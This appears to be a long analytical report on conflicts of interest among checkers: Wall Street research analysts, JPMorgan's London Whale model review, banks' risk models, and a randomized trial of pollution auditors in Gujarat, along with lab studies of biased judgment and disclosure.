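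The comparison may understate the effect of the settlement's terms. SEC staff told GAO that some other firms had voluntarily followed the terms, which would narrow the gap between the groups. FINRA's enforcement record from 2005 to 2010 gives the study some support, but it contains few relevant cases. The five cases about banking conflicts at the twelve banks mostly involved disclosure failures, while three of the five at other firms involved bankers influencing analysts' pay.

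Some favouritism may have moved from ratings to a new label, "top pick". With only three ratings available, analysts increasingly gave this label to some of the stocks they rated a buy. A study of 3,563 top picks between 1999 and 2016, reported in Institutional Investor's *After Regulators Cracked Down, Wall Street Banks Cleaned Up Their Research*, found that they were more likely to be banking clients. They were still better investments than ordinary buy recommendations, so most were probably sincere. The bad ones showed more signs of serving the bank's interests, and institutions, unlike individual investors, avoided them.

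Research became less biased without clearly becoming more useful. GAO found three studies of whether recommendations became more profitable to follow, and only one suggested that they did. A study of earnings forecasts found that investment banks' analysts became less accurate relative to other analysts, while another found that analysts overestimated earnings by less than before.

### What analysts' pay depended on

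Groysberg and colleagues obtained a leading bank's pay records for 1988 to 2005 and matched them with public data on the analysts. Their main tests used 401 annual observations from 1994 onwards.

| Factor | Difference in pay, other things equal |
|---|---|
| Ranked an "All-Star" by *Institutional Investor* magazine | 61% higher |
| Named a top stock-picker by the *Wall Street Journal* | 23% higher |
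| Underwriting fees from companies the analyst covered | 7% higher per $1 million |
| Accuracy of earnings forecasts | No detectable difference |

An analyst who covered companies that paid the bank $3 million in underwriting fees earned over a fifth more than a similar colleague whose companies paid none. Very inaccurate forecasters risked losing their jobs, but among those who stayed, more accurate analysts were not paid more. Data from a second leading bank gave similar results.

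The All-Star ranking comes from a poll of institutional investors, who also vote on which brokers deserve their trading commissions. Groysberg and colleagues found that these votes explained the whole All-Star premium. So after regulators banned pay based on banking revenue, analysts still had a strong incentive to please large investors. This incentive is less one-sided than the banking one, because although a fund that owns a stock may not welcome a sell recommendation, a fund deciding whether to buy wants an honest opinion.

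Median pay fell to $647,500 by 2005. The loss of banking money may explain some of the drop, but market activity also fell, and pay had always followed it. The study has too few observations after 2003 to show whether pay was still linked to underwriting fees. The bank's 2005 evaluation booklet contained no measure of banking work, but staff said the bank had used similar measures in earlier years, when analysts' pay did rise with underwriting fees. An outsider who saw only the official criteria would have missed that link.

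The ban also allowed analysts' bonuses to depend on the profits of the whole firm, a large part of which comes from banking.

Analysts' career incentives also remained. Horton, Serafeim and Wu (2017) studied bank analysts who cover other banks, including some where they may later want to work. The analysts' first earnings forecast of the year was more optimistic for possible future employers than for other banks, and their last was more pessimistic. A low final forecast makes it easier for a bank to report that it beat expectations. The pattern became stronger after the settlement, and the analysts who showed it most were more likely to move to a more prestigious bank.

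Banks also lost some of their best-known analysts. Research published by the Cato Institute found that 31.1 percent of star analysts who left investment banks after the reforms went to hedge funds, private equity or venture capital, up from 24.1 percent before. The share did not rise among star analysts who left firms with little or no banking business, so the loss of banking-related pay is a likely cause.

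### What became of the independent research

The settlement required the banks to pay for independent research from firms with no underwriting business to protect, and to supply it to their customers. The requirement lasted about five years and expired for most of the banks in July 2009. The banks' reported breaches were mostly technical failures to tell customers that the research or its ratings were available. FINRA took two enforcement actions over similar failures.

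The requirement only gave customers something to compare the banks' reports with, so it left the banks' incentives unchanged. Independent analysts were not necessarily more cautious. GAO cites a study by Clarke and colleagues in which, after the reforms, analysts at firms with investment banking business issued fewer strong buy recommendations than independent analysts did.

IR Impact's *Analyst settlements and bad banking behavior* (2014) credits the settlement with encouraging independent research firms, as well as research sponsored by the companies it covers. Sponsored research brings back the conflict in a simpler form, because the company being assessed pays the analyst, as it does for a credit rating.

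### The Toys "R" Us offering

In April 2010 the retailer Toys "R" Us and its private equity owners invited ten banks to compete for a role in its planned share offering. Seven of the ten were bound by the settlement. The company asked each bank's analyst to present separately to its managers and owners on 5 May. FINRA found that the presentations were meant to check that the analysts' views, including on the company's valuation, matched what the bankers had said. Each bank understood that its analyst's performance would affect whether it got the work.

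Nine of the banks also gave Toys "R" Us a valuation that combined the views of their analysts and bankers. Kell (2014), in *Ten banks fined $43.5 million over Toys ‘R’ Us IPO conflicts*, quotes a Citigroup analyst's reaction to the planned pitch: "I so want the bank to get this deal!" A Barclays analyst later wondered whether his "fumble" had cost the bank business. Toys "R" Us offered all ten banks a role in the IPO, then withdrew the offering in 2013.

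In December 2014, FINRA fined the ten banks between $2.5 million and $5 million each for using analysts to win business and offering favourable research. The banks neither admitted nor denied the charges. Davis Polk's *FINRA Settles with Wall Street Banks* (2014) adds that no analyst attended the bankers' own pitch meetings and none explicitly promised favourable research. FINRA had taken a broad view of what counts as a pitch, treating all the time between when a company announced its plans and when it chose its banks as a "solicitation period", during which analysts could talk to the company only to investigate it.

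The pressure came from the client, which questioned the analyst directly despite the barrier inside the bank. S&P had the same problem in 2017, when an issuer threatened to sue during a call with S&P's analysts. The stricter settlement did not prevent the conduct at the seven banks it covered, where FINRA found the same behavior as at the other three. Six of the ten banks had inadequate procedures for supervising analysts' part in pitches. Those procedures were easier to fix than the analysts' wish to see their bank win.

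### How the settlement ended

After five years, the banks could ask the court to change most of the settlement's terms, and the SEC expected to agree unless it thought a change was against the public interest. In 2010 the court removed many terms that the industry rules already covered. It refused one request, to let bankers and analysts discuss market trends without a chaperone, because that would undermine the separation between them.

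Two years later GAO recommended that the SEC formally assess whether the remaining terms should apply to the whole industry. The SEC agreed to do so, and its staff thought wider use of the terms could benefit all investors. FINRA officials were more doubtful, because the cost would fall on firms that nobody had accused of misconduct, some of them small.

The remaining banks asked the court in June and December 2025 to end all the restrictions. On 5 December the SEC (2025) consented, saying the change was in the public interest and citing Rule 2241. The federal court in New York approved it, and Cook later defended the decision against a 21 December article by Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman.

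SEC Commissioner Mark Uyeda argued for ending the settlement in a statement reprinted in Markets Media's *SEC Amends Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025). He said that Rule 2241 now deals with the same conflicts and, unlike the settlement, was open to public comment. He also blamed regulation since 2004 for a fall in research on small and medium-sized companies.

Some of the restrictions were hard to defend. The law firm Ropes & Gray lists examples from the banks' court filings. Bankers could not ask an analyst for the dial-in details of a public call, or tell an analyst that a client wanted an introduction.

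The argument about lost research is weaker. Cook himself attributes the decline to a variety of factors, and Uyeda did not estimate how much of it the settlement caused. Banks have less reason to pay for research that cannot bring in banking business, but ending the settlement will not bring back the lost funding, because Rule 2241 also bans paying analysts for such business.

Levitt mainly criticized the loss of chaperones. Cook replied that firms can still use them where appropriate and that other rules also protect investors. He noted that regulators had brought their later research cases under their own rules, never under the settlement, and that the settlement had not prevented the Toys "R" Us conduct. The point about Toys "R" Us is fair, but the absence of cases under the settlement is weak evidence against it, since an effective barrier leaves few violations to punish.

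Lofchie reports in *SEC Directors Defend Expiration of Global Research Analyst Settlement* that two senior SEC officials, Jamie Selway and Keith Cassidy, also answered Levitt. They called the current rules broader and easier to enforce, and said that keeping the settlement would favour "nostalgia over progress". They cited no data on how analysts behave under those rules.

The strongest evidence against the SEC's decision is the study by Corwin and colleagues, which found that bias persisted at banks bound only by the industry rules. The study covered the older rules, however. Rule 2711, for example, let bankers check draft reports for factual errors, while its replacement, Rule 2241, bars them from seeing drafts at all. The decision therefore depends on Rule 2241 preventing the bias that the older rules did not, and no published study seems to have tested whether it does.

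No study yet appears to have measured what has happened since the restrictions ended. Researchers could repeat Corwin and colleagues' comparison to see whether the former settlement banks start to favour their clients again. The answer may take years, because any decline could be as gradual as the original improvement, which continued as new analysts replaced old ones. FINRA is also reviewing its own research rules, and if it loosens them soon, researchers will find it harder to separate the effects of the two changes.

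## Banks' own risk models and the staff who check them

A large bank usually builds the models that measure its risk, uses them to run its business and employs the people who check them, so any separation has to be between departments of the same company. JPMorgan Chase had several such separations in 2012, but they failed one after another while a single portfolio lost $6.2 billion.

Value at risk, or VaR, is the loss that a portfolio should exceed only on an unusually bad day. A trading desk with a VaR of $100 million should lose more than that on about one trading day in twenty.

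Banks cap each trading desk's VaR. If a new model halves the figure, traders can roughly double their positions without breaching the cap. Regulators also use VaR to set how much capital a bank must hold against its trading. Capital is shareholders' money that absorbs losses, and banks generally want to hold less of it because it costs them more than borrowing.

### The traders' new model

The losses came from JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office (CIO), which invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. Its London traders traded credit derivatives, whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. Their positions were so large that competitors nicknamed one trader the London Whale. The fullest accounts come from the bank's task force, in January 2013, and a US Senate subcommittee, in March 2013.

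In January 2012 the portfolio helped push the whole bank's VaR over its limit of $125 million. Senior executives, including chief executive Jamie Dimon, approved a limit of $140 million until the end of the month. Meanwhile, the CIO was preparing a new VaR model, which it expected to lower the figure sharply.

The model's builder was a mathematician in the CIO who had never built a VaR model. According to the task force, he reported to the trader who had told him to build it, and he didn't get all the help he asked for. The two men and the CIO's market risk staff believed the existing model overstated risk. They may have been sincere, and new international capital rules gave the bank another reason to update the model. But nobody in the CIO had a similar incentive to look for ways the old model understated risk.

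### The review before approval

JPMorgan had a separate team, the Model Review Group, that had to approve new models. As the temporary limit neared its end, the trader told the modeler to keep up the pressure on the reviewers. JPMorgan's traders wanted to speed up a model update that would help them, whereas managers at S&P had slowed down one that would lose them business.

The reviewers noticed a serious weakness in the model's operation, which relied on staff copying and pasting data by hand through a series of spreadsheets. They considered this error-prone but approved the model on 30 January, on the condition that the CIO automate the process. They had no good reason to think it could do so in time. The CIO was still using spreadsheets when the bank dropped the model in May.

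The reviewers also required only limited testing against past profits and losses. They did not compare the new model's results with the old one's, reasoning that the new model was more sophisticated and so should be more accurate. The task force found some evidence that the pressure made the reviewers work faster and overlook operational flaws.

### A formula that halved the volatility

The approval immediately halved the CIO's reported VaR. For 27 January, the old model gave $132 million and the new one $66 million. In April the bank reported an average of $67 million for the first quarter. On 10 May it restated the figure as $129 million using the old method, according to GlobalCapital's *Trust is the first casualty of VaR*.

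Treasury & Risk (2013) reported that part of the drop came from a formula error in the spreadsheet. To measure how much a rate had moved, the spreadsheet was supposed to divide the change by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. For a rise from 2.0 to 2.2 percent, it produced 4.8 percent (0.2 divided by 4.2) instead of 9.5 percent (0.2 divided by 2.1). The task force thought the error had probably halved the measured volatility, but it could not establish how much of the fall in VaR was due to the error.

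There is no sign that anyone made the mistake on purpose. It went undetected partly because everyone in the CIO expected a much lower VaR. A formula that doubled VaR would have put the desk far over its limit, and the traders would probably have had someone check every cell that day.

The model removed a warning while the traders were building their positions, though it did not determine which trades they made. The face value of the portfolio's net positions grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion three months later.

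### How the other checks failed

The CIO also had its own risk managers. The task force found that some of them did not feel independent enough to challenge the office's practices, according to CFO, a magazine for finance executives. The CIO's risk committee met infrequently, and its chief risk officer, appointed in early 2012, was still learning the job while the traders built up their positions.

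The portfolio had several risk limits besides VaR. The Senate subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the CIO's risk limits and warning levels in the first four months of 2012. Managers mostly responded by raising the limits or questioning the measures. Early in the year, one measure that the bank calculated for regulators indicated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion within 12 months. A senior CIO risk manager dismissed the figure as "garbage", but it was within about $100 million of the eventual loss.

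A separate group in the finance department checked the prices that traders gave their positions. The positions were in derivatives that traded rarely, so on any day there was a range between what buyers offered and what sellers asked. The traders had normally used the midpoint. As losses grew, they moved to the more favourable end of the range, and the finance group accepted most of their prices because they still fell within it. JPMorgan later lowered its reported first-quarter profit by $459 million after tax because it no longer trusted that the traders had priced the positions in good faith.

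| Separation | Where it gave way |
|---|---|
| Modeler and traders | The modeler reported to a trader |
| Model Review Group | It approved the model with known flaws and no comparison with the old one |
| CIO risk managers | Some did not feel free to challenge the office |
| Risk limits | Managers raised them or disputed the measures |
| Price checks | The finance group accepted any price within a wide range |

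JPMorgan agreed in September 2013 to pay about $920 million to American and British regulators. The bank's own investigation also lacked independence. Harvey Pitt, a former SEC chairman, told Fortune (2013) that hiring outside law firms did not make the review less biased as long as JPMorgan employees were directing it. This is a good reason for caution about whom the task force blamed. Its account of the model is easier to trust because the findings embarrassed the bank, and because the Senate subcommittee, which obtained internal documents and emails, described the same events more harshly.

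### What regulators had already asked for

JPMorgan's reviewers approved the model nine months after US regulators had told banks how to check such models. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, including JPMorgan's main one, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* in 2011. The guidance, known as SR 11-7, became the main American text on the subject.

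The guidance already called for "effective challenge", which the regulators said depended on reviewers' incentives, competence and influence. Validation should generally be done by people who had not developed the model, did not use it and had no stake in whether it passed. The regulators suggested tying reviewers' pay to the quality of their reviews. They also wanted reviewers to have explicit authority to escalate their findings, and a boss with enough standing to ensure that someone acted on them.

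The Federal Reserve and OCC allowed a bank's model developers and users to do some of the validation if an independent party critically reviewed their work. The regulators judged independence by its effect on models, such as whether the bank had changed or restricted any of them after a review.

Several passages come close to describing the CIO. The regulators warned that users rarely challenge a result that benefits them and that spreadsheets are particularly prone to error. A bank that adjusted a model was supposed to test both versions' forecasts against actual outcomes. If the new version did no better, the bank should expect to make more changes before replacing the old one. If validation found significant deficiencies, the bank should either fix them before using the model or use it only under very tight constraints.

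JPMorgan's Model Review Group neither built the model nor traded on it, so it met the structural part of this standard. But its review was not rigorous enough, and it had too little influence. It accepted a promise to fix the spreadsheets later, which offered little more protection than having no reviewer.

### The 2026 replacement

The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. Their new guidance keeps the idea of effective challenge but is shorter and gives banks more discretion.

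| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Who validates | Generally people who did not develop the model, do not use it and have no stake in the result | Experts with "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity" |
| Existing models | Review at least once a year | Timing depends on the model |
| Serious flaws | No use, or very tight constraints, until fixed | Changes "may be warranted" |
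| Challenges from users | Encouraged, with a warning that users tend to question only results that hurt them | Encouraged, without the warning |
| Validators' pay | Can reward critical, unbiased review | Not discussed |
| Which banks | All, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |

The Federal Reserve now states that examiners will not criticise a bank for failing to comply with the guidance, though they can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. The agencies had already adopted the same principle for all their guidance in 2021, so this is less of a change than it seems. But the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the handbook its examiners had used to review banks' models. The OCC had begun loosening the standard for small banks in 2025, when it told them they did not have to validate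 their models every year.

The new definition excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic, but JPMorgan's VaR calculation would still count as a model because it applied a statistical theory. A bank could more easily argue that the guidance doesn't cover a spreadsheet that only prepares data for a model.

It is too early to tell whether validation has become weaker. The London Whale model passed review under the stricter text, so the wording probably matters less than whether managers and examiners act on what reviewers find.

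On 4 November the OCC (2026) partly addressed the exclusion of generative AI by issuing a framework for its examiners. The framework calls AI "Super Intelligence", the US government's new term. It bases the strength of controls, including independent validation, on the harm a failure could do, not on how advanced the system is. A simple program that can start payments may therefore need more checking than a sophisticated one that only drafts internal documents. The framework does not create new expectations for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

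### Trading risk at weakly capitalised banks

The London Whale is one case, and JPMorgan was not short of capital at the time. Researchers have looked for bias across many banks by checking whether the banks that would gain most from reporting less risk do report less.

Regulators count exceptions, the days on which a bank loses more than its value at risk (VaR). They use a stricter VaR that losses should exceed on only one trading day in a hundred, or two to three times a year. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*, found that banks had substantially more exceptions in the quarter after their equity capital fell. Their data covered banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013. In a 2014 draft, Begley and colleagues estimated that a one-standard-deviation fall in equity led to three times as many exceptions. The pattern was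 stronger at banks with large trading operations and when the whole financial system was under stress.

The underreporting could be innocent, because banks lose capital in turbulent markets, when a model based on calmer months will underestimate risk even if nobody has tampered with it. Begley and colleagues tested whether it was deliberate by using a jump in the capital rules that changes how much a bank can expect to gain from underreporting. The results supported their view that banks were trying to save capital.

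The rules set a bank's capital requirement by scaling its VaR up to a ten-day loss and multiplying that by a number that depends on the bank's exceptions over the past year. The multiplier is 3 for up to four exceptions, jumps to 3.4 at five, and rises in steps to 4 at ten. Suppose a bank's true ten-day VaR is $100 million. If the bank reports this accurately, it needs $300 million in capital. If it reports $80 million, it needs only $240 million. But with normally distributed losses, underreporting should lead to about eight exceptions a year, which raise the multiplier to 3.75 and the requirement back to $300 million.

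The penalty is thus about the right size to cancel the gain, but the bank saves $60 million at once and loses the benefit only as exceptions accumulate. That delay may be very valuable to a bank that is short of capital this quarter. Banks could also make exceptions less likely by counting fees and interest income in the daily profits they compared with VaR, as many of the largest did in the 2000s.

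### Loans that several banks rated

Most of a typical bank's capital requirement comes from loans rather than trading. Under the international Basel II rules, many large banks could use their own estimates of each borrower's chance of default to calculate it. For a typical company loan of $100 million, lowering that estimate from 2 to 1 percent cuts the required capital from about $9.2 million to $7.4 million.

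Several banks often share one large loan, and each estimates the borrower's chance of default. Matthew Plosser and João Santos, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compared these estimates in a study published in 2018. They found that banks with less capital gave lower estimates than the other lenders to the same company. Across a bank's whole portfolio, the gap could reach 1 percentage point.

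The relationship held when Plosser and Santos looked at changes in capital within the same bank, so it doesn't seem to arise only because some banks are more optimistic than others. Weakly capitalised banks' risk estimates were also a poorer guide to the interest rates those banks charged, which suggests that the banks relied on other information when their own money was at stake.

Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig found stronger evidence of this in Germany, where banks moved their loans to the model-based rules in stages after 2007. A single bank could have some loans under its own models and others under fixed risk weights set by regulators. In a 2016 version of their study, the banks' models underestimated default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. Loans made under the model-based rules defaulted more often than loans under the fixed weights, yet required less capital.

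The banks charged higher interest on the loans that their models rated as safer, so their lending staff seem to have known about the extra risk. The financial crisis could explain why honest models underestimated defaults, but it does not explain these higher rates. German supervisors had approved the models before banks could use them to calculate their capital requirements, so official review did not remove the bias.

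### Limits on what models may decide

Regulators have responded partly by giving the models less influence. In May 2012, the month JPMorgan disclosed its losses, the Basel Committee, which sets international bank rules, proposed to stop using VaR to set trading capital. It later chose a measure based on the average loss across the worst 2.5 percent of outcomes. This measure captures extreme losses better than VaR, but banks still calculate it themselves.

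The committee's 2017 reforms ended the use of banks' own models for operational risk, such as fraud and system failures, and restricted their use for loans to large companies. They also introduced an output floor, which limits how far a bank's modelled total risk can fall below the figure from the regulators' standard method.

Regulators base a bank's capital requirement on its risk-weighted assets. Suppose these total $100 billion under the standard method and $60 billion under the bank's own models. The floor is 72.5 percent of the standard figure, so the bank must use $72.5 billion instead of $60 billion. If it must hold capital equal to 10 percent of the total, the floor raises its requirement from $6 billion to $7.25 billion.

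The European Union began phasing in the floor in 2025 and plans to reach the full 72.5 percent in 2030. Large banks in the United States have faced a stricter version since the Dodd-Frank Act, because they must meet the standard requirement regardless of their models' results. US agencies proposed another package of capital changes in March 2026, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog.

The main objection to a floor is that it can ignore differences in risk. If one of two unrated companies is much safer than the other, a bank's model might give their loans risk weights of 30 and 90 percent, while the standard method gives both 100 percent. Once the floor determines the bank's capital requirement, the bank can replace the safer loan with the riskier one and earn more interest without needing extra capital. The floor could then encourage risk-taking, which capital rules are supposed to limit.

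European banks have pressed this argument hardest. They keep many low-loss mortgages on their own books, whereas American banks sell a large share of theirs to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC had similarly warned that blanket caution within banks could discourage them from improving their models.

The objection is strongest if the models' reported results are accurate. The German study suggests that much of what the banks knew about risk appeared in their interest rates but not in the figures they gave regulators, so the floor may discard less information than it seems to. The floor also changes the bank's incentive in a way that a validation team cannot. In the example, the bank gains nothing by lowering its estimate from $70 billion to $60 billion, whoever builds or reviews the model. It still gains by lowering an honest estimate of $90 billion to $75 billion,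 and only a good reviewer could stop that.

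## Experiments on who picks and pays the checker

Financial regulators usually changed several things at once, which makes it hard to tell which change mattered. For example, the twelve banks that settled over stock research got stricter separation between research and banking, large penalties and outside monitors together. Experiments can compare arrangements more cleanly because they assign people to them at random. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, a new way of choosing, paying and checking pollution auditors cut false reports by about 80 percent. Laboratory experiments suggest that checkers can also be biased without knowing it, and that disclosing a conflict of interest can make their advice worse.

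### Auditors hired by the plants they audit

In 1995 farmers in Gujarat went to court over factory waste in an irrigation canal. In response, the state's High Court required heavily polluting plants to get a yearly audit from an outside firm, in addition to inspections by the state regulator. *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, which helped fund the later trial, reports that nobody involved thought the audits worked.

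*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a system in which each plant chose and paid its own auditor, much as a bond seller chooses and pays a rating agency. Auditors visited a plant three times a year, measured its air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

The court had added safeguards. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, its teams had to be recertified every two years, and it could lose its certification for a false report. But plants could reportedly buy a report for as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200, and they paid about 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the trial, cost about 40,000. At those prices, auditors cannot have taken all the measurements they reported.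 The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and gave them little more than a formal review.

### The trial

The trial covered all 473 eligible plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions of Gujarat. A lottery assigned 233 of them to a new arrangement for the 2009 and 2010 audits, while the other 240 kept hiring their own auditors.

| | Usual arrangement | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
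| Who picks the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays | The plant | A central pool |
| Fee | Negotiated, about 24,000 rupees on average | Fixed at 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Re-checks | Very little oversight | Unannounced, for 20% of readings |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year |

Engineering colleges did the re-checks, measuring the same pollutants at the same places, typically ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

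The researchers raised the money for the pool themselves, so the trial did not test whether plants would pay into one.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at some of the plants that hired their own auditors. They did not warn those auditors or pass the results to the regulator. Duflo and colleagues could therefore compare auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups. Researchers who study appraisals and credit ratings can rarely make such a comparison.

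### Readings just under the limit

The legal limit for suspended particles, a form of air pollution, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported 73 percent of plants at between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, and only 7 percent above it. The re-checks found 19 percent of plants in that range and 59 percent above the limit.

Home appraisals similarly bunch at the contract price, but that price may be correct. The pollution re-checks did not bunch just below the limit, which rules out two innocent explanations for the bunching in the auditors' reports, that plants cleaned up just enough to comply and that the regulator chose a limit most plants could barely meet. The re-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Auditors with no measurements apparently wrote down a number slightly below the limit, even when the true reading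 would have made the client look better.

The pattern held across eight air and water pollutants. The figures below come from the regression estimates of Duflo and colleagues.

| Share of readings | Usual arrangement: auditors, re-checks | New arrangement: auditors, re-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Within the limit | 85%, 56% | 67%, 62% |
| Between 75% and 100% of the limit | 37%, 10% | 18%, 9% |

Under the usual arrangement, auditors overstated compliance by 29 percentage points. The new arrangement cut that to about 5 points, but some false reporting clearly continued. For suspended particles, auditors under the new arrangement still reported 39 percent of plants as just under the limit, compared with 14 percent in the re-checks.

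About three in ten plants filed no audit report in a given year, and the dirtiest plants may have been the most likely not to file. When Duflo and colleagues reweighted the plants that reported to resemble the whole sample, the estimated improvement fell from 23 points to 19.

Many audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit under the new one. A tendency for better auditors to volunteer for the new arrangement therefore does not explain the result.

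### Cleaner plants

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new arrangement. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from J-PAL, the research network that ran the trial, puts the reduction at 28 percent. Nearly all of the reduction came from water pollution. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and it shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the most extreme readings are capped.

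The share of readings within the limit barely changed because the plants that cut pollution were mostly far above it, where the regulator was much more likely to punish them. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 percent of cases when a reading was up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70 percent when it was over ten times the limit. Plants responded to accurate reports when they expected punishment. At S&P and JPMorgan, by contrast, some of the checkers' warnings were accurate but managers did not act on them.

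Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. They call these numbers far from definitive, because the estimates use rough values for the harm from pollution and count only part of the cost of reducing it.

### Which parts made the difference

A lottery decided which plants entered the new arrangement, so the experiment can separate the effect of the whole package from everything else that was happening in Gujarat. It doesn't show how much of that effect came from the random assignment of auditors, the central pool, the higher fee or the re-checks, because every plant in the new arrangement got all four. There were too few plants to test each part alone.

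Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on each other. If a pool pays the auditor but the plant still chooses, the plant can pick a lenient one. Random assignment does little if the fee is too low to cover the cost of the measurements. Without re-checks, an auditor could take a higher fee and still accept a bribe. This reasoning is persuasive, but the trial did not test it.

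Accuracy pay started a year after the rest of the new arrangement, which provides some evidence of its separate effect. At the start of the second year, the pollution that auditors reported at plants under the new arrangement jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend. There was no such jump at the other plants. However, other changes at the same time may have contributed. For example, the number of audit firms working under the new arrangement rose from 18 in the first year to 27 in the second.

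The re-checks themselves may also have improved accuracy. Auditors whose work had recently been re-checked at a plant that hired them directly became more accurate at such plants, presumably because they realised it could happen again.

Gujarat's auditors always knew the legal limit, just as home appraisers usually know the contract price, yet bunching fell by more than half under the new arrangement. The 2009 appraisal code left both the choice of appraiser and the random checks with the lender, which may help explain why it had a smaller effect. But pay for accuracy is much harder to design for appraisals and credit ratings than for pollution readings, which someone can repeat within two weeks. A house value is partly an opinion, and a credit rating may take years to prove wrong.

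Random assignment also has a drawback when a checker needs a long time to understand a client, so Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning financial auditors for several years at a time. The Senate's 2010 plan for rating agencies would have assigned them in a similar way but left the seller paying. Proposals to pay AI evaluators from pooled funds would also change who pays.

### What Gujarat kept

The regulator's leaders approved the reforms in 2012, but the High Court also had to agree. Random assignment and fixed fees began only in January 2015. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither auditors nor officials can choose who audits a plant. Plants pay a fixed fee for the audit, according to J-PAL.

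Gujarat did not keep the re-checks after the trial. J-PAL announced in *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* that auditors' work would be double-checked, but 3ie found in 2019 that officials were still reviewing the reports instead of sending anyone to repeat the measurements. A former official said the regulator had adopted the feasible suggestions and left the rest for later. The trial never tested random assignment and fixed fees without re-checks, so its 80 percent reduction may not apply to the scheme Gujarat runs.

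Regulators in Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered the model but did not adopt it. Neither state had a system of outside auditors to build on.

National rules followed in August 2025, when the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) required random assignment of auditors to projects. But the rules also list audits "upon assignment by the project proponent" (the company itself) among an auditor's tasks, so a company that assigns its own auditor can choose one it expects to be lenient. The rules ban auditors with family or financial ties to the company, but leave fees to later guidelines. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that the rules do not mention conflicts of interest from how auditors are paid. In June 2026 the environment minister described third-party audits as mandatory for industry, according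 to *Third-Party Audits Mandated to Curb Illegal Mining* (2026).

### Bias that people do not notice

Many of Gujarat's auditors must have known that their reports were false, because they reported measurements they never took. Laboratory experiments study a different problem, in which the checker examines real evidence and sincerely reaches the conclusion that suits one side.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, compared the public statements and private judgments of people affiliated with someone who had a stake in the answer. The private judgments leaned the same way as the public statements, even though participants had a clear incentive to be objective in private. If they had only been trying to please their side, their private judgments should have been neutral, so Moore and colleagues conclude that participants believed their own biased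 assessments.

An older experiment shows how large such a bias can be. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) gave pairs of people the same file on a $100,000 lawsuit over a road accident. One person in each pair took the injured person's side and the other took the defendant's, and both could earn a bonus for predicting what a judge had awarded. Their predictions differed by about $18,600 on average when they learned their side before reading the file, and by about $6,900 when they learned it afterwards.

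This suggests that people's interests affect how they read the evidence as well as what they report. A common explanation is that self-interest works automatically, while professional duty takes conscious effort. If so, it matters when a checker learns which answer the client wants. An appraiser who receives the sales contract with the order is like the participants who knew their side from the start.

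The laboratory results can be reconciled with those from Gujarat, where accuracy pay seemed to work. The Gujarat trial also removed the plant's power to hire and pay the auditor, whereas participants in the laboratory kept their tie to one side while being rewarded for accuracy. Accuracy pay can discourage a checker from lying, but it does less to correct one who already believes the biased answer is accurate.

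### Students and professionals

Most of these experiments used students, who played for small sums and had no licence or reputation to lose. Professionals have more training and more reason to be careful, but they may also have much more money at stake and clients they have known for years. The student results could therefore understate the bias as easily as overstate it.

The few results from professionals give no sign that training removes this bias. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) describes an experiment in which professional auditors judged the same ambiguous accounts. The auditors were about 30 percent more likely to approve the accounts when they imagined working for the company that had produced them. Because they only imagined a client, the result is better evidence of how easily a role affects judgment than of how large the bias is in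 real audits. A study of how people judge conflict-of-interest policies, reported by Carnegie Mellon University, found motivated bias among doctors and a stronger pattern among financial planners.

In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) call their theory of how this happens moral seduction. According to it, professionals don't realise how far conflicts of interest have compromised them. If so, a signed promise of independence would be weak protection, because a compromised auditor could sign it sincerely.

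### When disclosure makes advice worse

Regulators often require a checker to disclose a conflict instead of removing it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested disclosure with jars of coins. Participants guessed each jar's value after seeing it briefly from a distance and reading a suggestion from an adviser who had examined it more closely. They earned more for accurate guesses.

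Advisers who earned more when the guess was accurate suggested about $16 on average. Those who earned more when the guess was high suggested about $20 when the guessers did not know how the advisers were paid, and about $24 when they did.

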